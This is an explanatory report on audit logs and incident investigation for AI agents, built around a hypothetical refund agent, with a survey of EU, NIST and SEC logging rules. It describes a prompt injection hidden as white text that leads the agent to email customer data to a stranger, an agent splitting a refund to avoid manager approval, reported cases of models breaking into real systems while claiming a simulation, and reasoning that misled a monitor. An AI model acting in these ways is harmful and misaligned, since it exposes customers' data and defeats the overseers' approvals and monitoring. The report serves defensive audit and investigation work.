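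| Agent-Warden | Cui and colleagues | 0.2–3.5% |

An independent record can take up more storage than the logs it checks. Dai and colleagues calculate that their ledger needs only 1.08 times as much space as the logs, but in practice it took 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the recorder kept each version.

The larger burden is probably the staff time needed to write matching rules for each log format, update them when the format changes and investigate mismatches. The program flagged 37 clean logs before the researchers extended their exemptions, which suggests how much of this work a new deployment could require.

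Keeping an independent record creates a second store of personal data. eunomia-bpf warns that AgentSight's files can contain prompts, responses and file paths. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every type of consequential action, but keeping only the fields the rules require. For refunds, the shop could keep the amount, payee, ticket, outcome and payment number from the refund service, without storing the customer's complaint again.

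## Reconstructing what happened and who was responsible

Even with a complete log and independent records, someone still has to work out what went wrong. Suppose ticket 5127 had gone differently. The customer pasted a repair guide from a website into the ticket, and the guide contained an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI agent to send the customer's details to address B. The agent obtained its approval and paid the 340 euros as before, but then emailed the customer's name, home address and order history to address B. Three days later, the customer complained that a stranger had phoned about the coffee machine.

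### The investigation step by step

1. Fix the action in dispute. The phone call is in none of the shop's logs, so the investigator looks for a recorded action that could explain it. The mail server's log lists one message about this ticket to an address other than A, and it matches entry 6 of the agent's log.
2. Gather the logs before they expire. The shop deletes ticket texts after 90 days, and the model provider may keep its copy for only 30. The investigator copies everything, checks the seals and notes any gaps.
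3. Order the events by entry numbers and shared identifiers. The agent opened the customer record at entry 2 and sent the email at entry 6.
4. Recover what the agent had read. The investigator searches the standing instructions, the ticket, the customer record and every tool result for address B, and finds it only in the ticket. This search has to use the stored text, because white letters don't show on the ticket screen.
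5. Apply the rules. The run complied with the approval rule and the ticket rule, and violated the address rule.
6. Follow the delegation chain. The support agent sent the email under Ana's authority. The manager approved a payment to P, which didn't cover an email to anyone.
7. State what remains undecided.

The fourth step shows where the agent could have found address B, but not that the hidden line caused the email. To test whether it did, the shop can rerun the task with a dummy mail server, several times with the line and several times without it, because the model may act differently each time. If the agent writes to B in most runs with the line and in none without it, the line is very probably the cause. This test requires the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

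Nian and colleagues describe the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). For the misdirected email, the shop could fill them in like this:

| Part | Meaning | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| s | The action | Email to B, entry 6 |
| c | Its context | Sent after the refund, with no earlier attempt or refusal |
| ν | Comply or violate | Violates the address rule |
| r | Responsibility chain | Support agent, acting for Ana |
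| σ | Protection of the evidence | Hash chain with an outside witness |

The verdict has no place for open questions, so the shop should list them beside it. Nobody yet knows who put the line into the guide. The caller may have got the customer's details from somewhere else, such as the courier. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done a complete audit of this kind on a deployed system.

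### Three kinds of responsibility

As with a token, Ana's name in the chain doesn't mean that she is at fault. The chain only answers the first of these questions:

| Question | Answer for the email | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Which component acted? | The support agent requested the email, and the mail server sent it | Both systems' logs |
| Which input or step caused the outcome? | The hidden line, together with the lack of a check on the recipient | Ticket text, configuration records, reruns |
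| Which person or organisation answers for it? | Probably the shop, towards its customer | Law, contracts and the shop's own division of duties |

Ana assigned an ordinary ticket and never chose the address. Whoever wrote the hidden line deserves most of the blame, but the log doesn't show who that was. Within the shop, responsibility may lie with the team that gave the agent an email tool without restricting its recipients. If the harness supplier promised such a restriction and it failed, the shop might have a claim against the supplier. The log provides evidence on these questions but isn't enough to settle them.

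An incident can also have more than one cause. Removing either the hidden line or the agent's ability to write to strangers would have prevented the disclosure. An investigation that identifies only prompt injection as the cause leaves the shop exposed to other doctored tickets.

### How well software finds the decisive step

Researchers have built tools that read the record of a failed run and name the agent and step responsible. They don't all mean the same thing by "responsible". Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run:

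```
Point of no return: the earliest step t after which every continuation fails
Earliest fix:       the earliest step t whose correction makes the run succeed
```

In the refund run, the point of no return is entry 6, because the agent could still have written to A until it sent the email. The earliest fix is probably at entry 1, where reading only the ticket's visible text would have kept address B out of the prompt. Chen and colleagues add that if a later component is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, they attribute the failure to that component. If the shop had an outgoing email filter, they would attribute the failure to the filter.

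To test such tools, Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts mark the responsible component and step. Zhang and colleagues produced their labels automatically, by having a model correct one step of a failed run at a time and rerun the rest until the run succeeded. They also inserted faults into successful runs, then used more than 2,000 labelled failures to train a small model to find the decisive step.

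*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems used to test methods for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best methods in that study found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. The highest recent scores on Who&When come from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which describes a filter that removes irrelevant parts of the log before a model reads it.

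| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Original Who&When study | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgenTracer, hand-built systems in Who&When | 69.1% | 20.7% |
| AgenTracer, automatically built systems in Who&When | 69.6% | 42.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full record and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
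| *Cascade Failure Attribution* | 72.3% | 50.0% |

The tests differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In the AgenTracer rows and the last two rows for Chen and colleagues, the tool was also given the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have. Without it, accuracy on the full record in Chen and colleagues' tests fell to 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps.

Even in the best result, the step identified is wrong half the time. Identifying the right step is harder than describing the fault, which the model readers in the Hearsay study usually managed.

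The gap between the partial and full records matters most for log design. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. The refund case would be this kind of failure, because the hidden line is in the agent's input and a log of outputs would show only an email to an unfamiliar address.

Causes that come long before their effects are also hard to find. In one of the systems that Chen and colleagues tested, the tool found the right step in 52% of failures that began in the last third of a run, but in only 8% of those that began in the first third. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, agents named the wrong sales region. A small model identified a visible programming error at step 6 as the cause, but the failure began at step 2, when an agent fetched a file with the wrong date.

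The experts' labels are uncertain. Chen and colleagues' experts, before discussing their disagreements, scored 0.64 for agreement on which step was responsible, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies arguing that failures often have no single responsible step. It also warns that the position of the labelled step can distort scores, since a tool may do well by learning where in a run mistakes usually occur.

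These tools were tested on explaining why agents failed at tasks, mostly using models from 2025, and none of the tests involved a breach of a security rule. The shop doesn't need such a tool to find entry 6, because the address rule identifies it. It could use one to suggest possible causes, which the investigator would then check against the ticket text and the reruns.

### LEDGER

An agent may end a run with a claim such as "I have sent the customer a confirmation." *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that links such claims to the actions, files and checks behind them, so a reviewer can work backwards from a claim.

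LEDGER runs beside the agent and copies the session's transcript. Ordinary code first turns the transcript into records of messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups the records into pieces of work and phases, and connects them with labelled links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". In the shop's case, a "supports" link might lead from the agent's claim to entry 6, where the reviewer would find address B.

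Kim and colleagues show two examples from Codex. In the first, the agent analysed air-quality measurements. Its first script failed because a software package was missing. The links led from the final report through the repaired script and the tables to the original data. In the second, the agent added a function to a programming library. The final status reported one passing test run, but the links showed that an earlier run had covered the main behaviour and a later one a special case the agent noticed afterwards.

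The two examples show that a reviewer can follow such links, but both sessions were successful and neither contained a planted false claim. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the links are correct, whether the same session produces the same links twice, or whether reviewers find more errors with LEDGER than without it.

LEDGER describes the links as an aid and keeps the original records visible, because the model that draws the links can be wrong. An investigator should therefore read the original record instead of relying on a link labelled "supports". Because LEDGER starts from the agent's own transcript, it can't reveal an action that the harness never recorded.

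### When the log is missing

Suppose B forwards the email to the customer, who sends it to the shop, but the shop has lost the agent's log. If several agents worked on the ticket, the text of the email may be the only evidence of which one wrote it.

Nian and colleagues tested a method for this situation called implicit execution tracing. While each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the agent's word choices according to a secret key. The shifts are too small for a reader to notice but form a statistical pattern. An auditor with the keys later slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key and looks for the points where the best match changes.

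In tests on groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87% of tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce, to the right agent. The passages it marked out overlapped with the true ones by 81 to 84%, and the order of contributions it recovered matched the true order with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95.

In a separate test with all agent names removed from the text, the method identified the agent in only 22 to 24% of cases, compared with 0 to 4% for the alternatives. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25% of the time, so this result only weakly supports using the method in a dispute.

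The method also has to be running before the incident, and it covers only text. It could suggest that the support agent drafted the email, but not who sent it, whether it broke a rule or what else the agent did. Nian and colleagues tested the method against accidental damage, such as missing names and redacted passages, but left deliberate attempts to remove the pattern as an open problem. They developed the method themselves and call for independent replication.

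Other systems' records would be far more useful to the shop. The mail server's log would still show the recipient and the time, and the ticket system would still contain the hidden line. But neither would show which standing instructions were in force during the run.

### Whether logged reasoning shows intent

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some harnesses log it. Suppose the logged reasoning before entry 6 reads, "The ticket asks me to send the details to B, so I will do that." An investigator might accept this as a reliable account of why the agent acted.

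Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people can look for an intent to misbehave in an AI system's written reasoning, though they called the method imperfect and possibly fragile.

Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that oversight depends on are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes.

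The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

In several security tests, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated, and in July Anthropic concluded that the model believed this. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that conclusion because the company had relied only on "what Claude said it believed".

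Anthropic tested the model's stated belief that the system was not real in two ways. First, it showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had said so for only about 1% of its actions. Second, Anthropic strengthened the evidence of a real system in the transcript and let the model continue. At one point in the run, this raised the share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took the harmful next step about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the system was real.

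The reasoning also misled monitoring software. When Anthropic ran a monitor over the transcript, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But in another incident, the monitor would probably have found nothing if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. Investigators should therefore assess the actions without the reasoning first, then read the reasoning for leads.

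The text before entry 6 can prove that the model produced those words at that point, if the provider's copy confirms them. It also shows that the model had read address B before sending the email. It can't prove that the stated reason was the real one, and the hidden line could still have been the cause even if the reasoning had never mentioned B. The reruns are better evidence of the cause because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. Neither kind of evidence shows intent in the sense a court might apply to a person.

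### Incidents that cross company borders

Several organisations hold evidence about the misdirected email. The shop has its agent's log, B's email provider has a record of whether the message arrived, and the website's owner may be able to tell who changed the repair guide. The Anthropic incidents show how much a reconstruction can depend on the organisation that ran the agent.

Anthropic described the first three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its two reports don't list every record, but they suggest a division like this:

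| Party | Records it probably held | What it could not establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Transcripts of the models' actions, tool results and reasoning | Everything that happened inside the affected systems, or who owned them all |
| Irregular, the partner that built the test environment | Configuration and network logs | Why the models acted as they did |
| Affected companies | Their own access logs | That the intruder was a model in a test, and whose model it was |

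Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic identified the three incidents the next day, the earliest dating from April, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not detected the activity. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

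An affected company with good logs can sometimes reconstruct for itself what an intruder did on its machines. In *Episode II*, a blog post for the security company Securonix, Beardslee writes that Hugging Face traced the route of the intrusion through its own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. However, a company still needs the operator's transcript to learn what the agent had been told to do.

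Anthropic had the transcripts but did not find every incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 runs. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident from January. The company found it in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

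Late discovery of an incident makes it harder for the affected company to investigate, because it may have deleted its access logs before the warning arrives. A useful warning gives the times, network addresses and accounts involved, so the recipient can search its remaining logs. Anthropic gave these technical details to the operators of a public software registry that one model had misused.

Outsiders also have to rely on what the operator releases. Anthropic published one transcript and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations, but agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff. If the incidents had led to a dispute, an affected company would have wanted similar access, or at least an investigator both sides trusted. Nian and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of how several parties, each with part of the record, can reach a joint verdict without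 any of them holding all of it.

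## What laws and official guidance require

Whether the shop must log its refund agent's work depends on where the shop operates, its industry and what the agent decides. Bookkeeping law generally requires a record of the 340-euro payment, but not of the earlier refusal or what the agent had read. The European Union has written logging duties specifically for AI systems. In the United States, the relevant duties come mostly from security controls for government systems and older rules for particular industries.

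### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Most of the duties in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) concern "high-risk" systems. The Act defines a provider as an organization that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses a system, so a company that builds an agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

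Article 12 contains the general logging duty. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a copy of the text with the current dates, the log must cover events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release
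- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

The article does not list fields for these events, so the provider has to work out which to record. For example, recording the configuration version in every entry would help with substantial modifications.

A separate paragraph requires a record of the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This requirement applies only to the systems in point 1(a) of the Act's Annex III, which carry out remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not apply to a company agent that handles loans or job applications.

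Article 12 covers only high-risk systems. Cybersecurity Law Report suggests that companies may need to log all autonomous decisions in agent deployments to comply with it, which is too broad for agents in general. The advice may still be sensible for high-risk agents, because nobody can know during a run which step will later turn out to be relevant to a risk.

### How long to keep the logs, and from when

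The Act sets the retention period for logs in Article 19(1) for providers and Article 26(6) for deployers, not in Article 12. Both must keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control. If the harness supplier stores the only copy, a deployer may have no logs to keep, so a company that wants the evidence should secure access by contract. The shop's plan to delete ticket texts after 90 days could also be a problem if the agent is high-risk, because the Act does not settle whether text stored separately counts as part of the log.

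The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many commercial pages still give the old date. One of them, *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), was accurate when it was published, but a company relying on it now would get the deadline wrong by 16 months.

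### When a company's agent is high-risk

The Act classifies a system by its use, so an agent's freedom to choose its own steps does not make it high-risk. Annex III does not include customer refunds, and the shop's agent therefore falls outside Article 12. Other agents at the same shop might not:

| Agent's task | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Refund a broken coffee machine | Not high-risk |
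| Rank job applicants | High-risk |
| Assign shifts based on employees' behaviour | High-risk |
| Decide whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments | High-risk |
| Flag refund claims that look fraudulent | Probably not high-risk, since the credit category excludes fraud detection |

Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the list, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment by a person. An agent that copies applicants' details into a standard form might qualify. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability. An agent that scores applicants would probably be profiling them.

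General-purpose agents complicate this scheme because their users can change the task with a sentence. Suppose the shop buys an office assistant that its supplier never intended for hiring, and a manager tells it to rank 80 applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The shop would then be responsible for ensuring that software it did not write can keep the required logs. An operator can reduce this risk with a rule on permitted tasks, provided the log records the task each user assigned.

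### The ISO/IEC standard on AI logging

The technical standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, could supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in any AI system, and is meant to be used with a risk management system.

National standards bodies finished voting on the ISO/IEC draft on 11 February 2026. A later listing shows the standard at the final-draft stage, the last before publication. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives it a 2026 number and refers to a final draft of the European edition. An earlier entry for that edition, prEN ISO/IEC 24970 (2025), listed 14 June 2027 as the publication date.

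The European edition matters most to companies subject to the AI Act. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. If the edition comes out on the planned date, companies would have less than six months to adapt their logs before the first high-risk duties begin. A company building a high-risk agent now can't wait for the edition and should start with the fields its own rules need.

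### The audit controls in NIST SP 800-53

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, binds US federal agencies and contractors that run systems for them. Other companies may adopt it voluntarily or agree to it in a contract. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, published by the programme that assesses cloud services for government use, reproduces all 56 controls and enhancements in the audit family. Five of them matter most for an agent's log:

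| Control | What it requires | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2, event logging | Choose the types of events to log, and explain why they are adequate for later investigations | Which events |
| AU-3, content of records | Record what happened, when, where, its source, its outcome and the identities involved | Any further fields |
| AU-9, protection | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion | Whom to alert after a breach |
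| AU-10, non-repudiation | Keep irrefutable evidence of who performed certain actions | Which actions |
| AU-12, record generation | Produce the chosen records on the chosen parts of the system | Which parts |

A log can satisfy AU-3 and still be of little use for checking the shop's standard. For the payment in entry 5, it could contain the event type, the time, the refund service, the support agent, the outcome "paid", and the names of Ana and the customer. AU-3 does not require the log to contain the 340 euros or the approved amount, and without them an auditor could not tell from the log whether the payment followed the approval rule. To record these amounts, the shop would have to use an enhancement to AU-3 that lets the organisation add fields.

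AU-10 suits agents because it covers an individual or a "process acting on behalf of an individual", which describes an agent working for Ana. But NIST assigns it only to systems where a failure would have severe consequences, and the organisation chooses which actions the control applies to. AU-9 lists write-once storage, storage on a separate system and cryptographic protection as enhancements, so the basic control does not require a hash chain.

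The organisation also decides how long to keep audit records, under another control, AU-11. Agencies set these requirements in their own documents, such as the U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025).

AU-6, which covers log review, leaves each organisation to define what reviewers should look for. FedRAMP's copy describes it as "organization-defined inappropriate or unusual activity". Unless someone at the shop had defined two refunds of 170 euros on one ticket as unusual, the reviewer would have no reason to examine them.

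The audit family also does not cover who may do what. trackr.live's *AU — Audit and Accountability*, a guide to the controls, explains that separate families govern access and identity. The access family includes dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve an action. This would suit large refunds, but the organisation again chooses which actions need it.

A compliant log may also be useless if nobody can search it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published logging guidance for federal agencies in August. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the guidance asks agencies to build their strategy around whether they can use the logs when an attack happens.

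### The planned controls for agents

NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select controls for a particular kind of system and explain how to apply them. It announced the project in August 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. On 20 October 2026, it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, or COSIS. An executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The new terms don't refer to a more powerful kind of system.

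NIST proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. The only draft on the project's page, an annotated outline from January 2026, covers predictive AI, such as software that estimates credit risk. The page has no draft for either kind of agent, so an agency deploying an agent today must apply the general controls itself.

An overlay could help fill the blanks in AU-2 and AU-3 by listing default events, such as refusals and handovers between agents, but it could not provide a default for the 200-euro limit.

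### The October 2026 practices

Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) after the summer's incidents in which AI models broke into real systems. The ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say they may also apply to deployers. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) encouraged all organisations that use super intelligence (SI) to adopt them.

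The practices define an SI agent as a system with at least one generative model and software that gives it tools. The refund agent fits that definition.

Two practices apply directly to audit logs. One is the fourth, which is to validate and secure monitors so that an organisation can rely on the software that watches its agents. Monitors need this protection because, as the document assumes elsewhere, agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, such as a weak password on a monitor. If the refund agent could edit the program that checks its log, a "comply" verdict would not be evidence that the agent had complied.

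The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. It comes before the practice on shutting down undesired activity, which makes sense for an operator because stopping an agent can destroy evidence in its machine's memory. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that the operator discards after the task. An operator that also follows this practice has to copy the log elsewhere before discarding the machine. The agencies also recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which would give the operator an independent record.

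The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Actions that result from prompt injection fall outside this definition because they count as instructed by an adversary.

| Event at the shop | SI control incident? |
|---|---|
| The agent emails customer details to B because of a hidden line in the ticket | No, since an attacker instructed it |
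| The agent splits a 340-euro refund on its own initiative to avoid asking the manager | Yes, if the shop considers it significant |
| The agent tries to split the refund, but the refund service stops it | Possibly a near-miss |

The email to B could still be a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition, and a breach of data protection law. To classify it, the shop needs to know what the agent had read. If the shop has already deleted the ticket text, it may be unable to tell whether the agent was following instructions when it sent the email.

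The second row also depends on the shop's policies. The definition includes "explicit or implicit" policies, so a split refund might count even under the original approval rule, which did not mention totals. A person can make that judgement, but a program cannot check a log against an unwritten rule.

More guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice about a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists areas for future work that include evidence collection and how to divide responsibilities between developers, deployers and users.

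### A financial rule and a health rule

Older record-keeping laws apply to an AI agent's work even though they don't mention agents, because they bind the company whatever tools it uses. They would apply, for example, to a US brokerage whose agent answers customers' emails and places their orders.

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep the communications they send and receive in their business, "and any approvals thereof". This applies whether an employee or a program wrote the message. If a supervisor approves an AI agent's email, the brokerage must keep that approval too. Rule 17a-3 requires a record of every order, "whether executed or unexecuted", including its terms and the time of entry.

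Brokers must keep these records for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. For electronic records, Rule 17a-4 allows either storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or a system that keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion and makes it possible to recreate the original record. A hash chain alone would not meet the requirements for the second option, because it reveals that a record was altered but cannot restore the original.

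The rules are less clear about the agent's internal steps. A database query or the prompt that the harness assembles may not count as a communication in the brokerage's business. A brokerage could keep every email and order and still lack the evidence to explain why the agent placed a particular order.

Health providers, insurers and their contractors have a broader but vaguer duty. Section 164.312(b) of the HIPAA Security Rule, issued by the US Department of Health and Human Services, requires them to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems" containing electronic health information. This includes a clinic's AI agent opening a patient's file to move an appointment. The rule does not specify which fields to record, so a log with only times and account names might comply.

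The same section requires organisations to assign each user a unique name or number for tracking their identity. An agent on a shared account would make that tracking difficult, though the rule's definition of a user, "a person or entity with authorized access", does not mention software. Section 164.316 requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, such as their policies and records of any action that the rule requires them to document. It does not mention raw audit logs, so keeping every log entry for six years is a cautious interpretation of the rule.

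### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What to record | How long | From when | Does it define a secure workflow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general duty | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Events relevant to risks, modifications and monitoring | At least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
| AI Act, biometric list | The same, for remote biometric identification | Time of use, database, matching input, people who verified | At least six months | 2 December 2027 | In part |
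| ISO/IEC 24970 | Nobody by itself | Events in AI systems | No binding period | Final draft in 2026 | No, its subject is logging |
| SP 800-53 audit controls | US agencies and their contractors | Events the organisation selects, with six kinds of content | The organisation decides | In force | No, the organisation does |
| Planned agent overlays | Nobody yet | No draft | No draft | No date | No draft |
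| October 2026 practices | Nobody, as they are voluntary | Evidence about incidents | No binding period | October 2026 | No, they rely on the operator's policies |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | US brokers | Orders, communications, approvals | At least three years for these records | In force | No |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US health organisations and their contractors | Activity in systems with health data | Six years for required documentation | In force | No |

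### Laws that do define conduct

As the last column suggests, the logging provisions generally require records without stating what secure conduct is. The laws around them more often specify conduct, sometimes regulating a single workflow closely.

The AI Act does this for remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is an approval rule much like the shop's:

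```
for every action d based on a match m,
there are two different people who each confirmed m before d
```

The Act also requires the log to identify the people who verified the result. However, the minimum list of fields includes neither the action that followed nor the time of each confirmation, so a log with only those fields could not prove that the confirmations came before the action. A provider that wants to be able to check whether the confirmation rule was followed has to record both as well.

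Another SEC rule, 15c3-5, is closer to the kind of control an agent needs. It requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to run automatic checks before each order goes out. These checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits "in the aggregate", a problem similar to the split refunds that the shop's first approval rule missed. They must also block orders that appear to be duplicates, which are similar to the repeated payments it missed. Brokers set the limits themselves.

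The SEC can punish a broker for inadequate limits or checks without having set those limits itself. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, and in 2013 it paid a $12 million penalty for breaking Rule 15c3-5.

US health privacy law takes a third approach, setting a vague goal and requiring each organisation to make it more specific. For most disclosures, an organisation must share only the minimum necessary information, which is a matter of judgement that can't be verified from a log field. For routine disclosures, the organisation must also write policies that limit what it shares.

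### Whether each organisation should write its own definition

Regulators have good reasons to leave the details to operators. Requiring approval for refunds above 200 euros might suit a shop that sells coffee machines, but a jeweller would have to approve nearly every refund and a seller of phone cases almost none. An operator can also change its rule the day after an agent finds a way around it, whereas the EU needed a legislative procedure to move a deadline.

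However, an organisation can write a weak definition and then comply with it perfectly. If the shop raised its limit to 10,000 euros, every refund would pass, the log would contain enough information to check every rule, and an auditor would report no violations. The customers whose data and money are at stake have no say in the limit. A small company may also adopt its software supplier's defaults without considering whether they fit.

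AU-2 provides a modest safeguard by requiring an organisation to explain why the events it logs are adequate for an investigation. Rule 15c3-5 provides a stronger one because it specifies the kinds of check a broker must have, lets the broker set the numerical limits, and lets the regulator challenge the result.

A similar rule for company agents could require written limits on payments, a list of permitted recipients for sensitive data, and a log with the fields needed to check both. The shop would still choose its own limit of 200 euros, but the rule would require it to set one. None of the general AI instruments in the table requires this for an ordinary refund agent. Rule 15c3-5 is only partial evidence that such a rule would work, because stock orders all have a price, a size and an account, while agents' tasks have far less in common. The rule would be easiest to apply to actions with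 equally regular fields, such as refunds and bank transfers, and hardest to apply to an agent that writes free text.

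## Testing whether a deployment meets its standard

The shop can say that its refund agent meets the standard only if the rules suit the workflow, the system follows them, and the log would show any violation. Evidence for one of these conditions does little to establish the others. A month without recorded violations could mean that the agent behaved well, that the rules didn't cover the real problems, or that the harness didn't log the violations.

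| Claim | How to test it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The rules suit the workflow | Apply them to past cases and compare the verdicts with the judgement of staff | Two refunds of 170 euros for one machine pass |
| The system keeps the rules | Try to make it break them | A hidden instruction leads to an email to a stranger |
| The log would reveal a breach | Commit known breaches and look for them | The audit program returns "comply" for an unapproved refund |

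The shop can test its rules against old refunds. Finance and support staff collect these refunds, including frauds and disputes, and mark each one acceptable or not. A program then applies the rules to the same cases, and every disagreement points to a rule that is too loose or too strict. Staff should also try to invent a harmful refund that complies with every rule, as the 190-euro payment to account Q did.

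### A test of the refund agent

The other two claims need a test copy of the shop's systems, with invented customers and money. The copy must include every tool and connection of the live system, according to *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), a filing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. If the shop left out its approval system, for example, the test could not reveal that the agent can approve its own requests.

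The test then has five steps:

1. Plant known actions. Testers replace the model with a script that sends the harness a fixed list of tool calls. They keep the list where the harness cannot read it, then look for each action in the log, with the right amount, payee and outcome.
2. Break the rules on purpose, first with the script and then with the real model.
3. Remove required fields from a copy of the log, one at a time, and rerun the audit program.
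4. Hold a timed investigation drill.
5. Repeat the relevant steps after any change to the model, tools or permissions.

The planted actions should include refusals, time-outs, retries and several tool calls in one reply. SWE-agent's logs lost calls from replies that contained several, and a script that sent one call at a time would not have revealed the fault.

Testers should run each scripted violation twice. With the shop's controls on, the system should stop the violation and log the refusal. With them off, the violation goes through, and the audit program should report it.

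| Scripted action | Controls on | Controls off: verdict from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 200 euros without approval | Paid | Comply |
| Refund 201 euros without approval | Refused | Approval rule: violate |
| Refund 170 euros twice on one ticket | Second refund refused | Revised approval rule: violate |
| Refund 340 euros to Q with an approval for P | Refused | Approval rule: violate |
| Refund 50 euros on a closed ticket | Refused | Ticket rule: violate |
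| Open a customer record, then email B | Email blocked | Address rule: violate |

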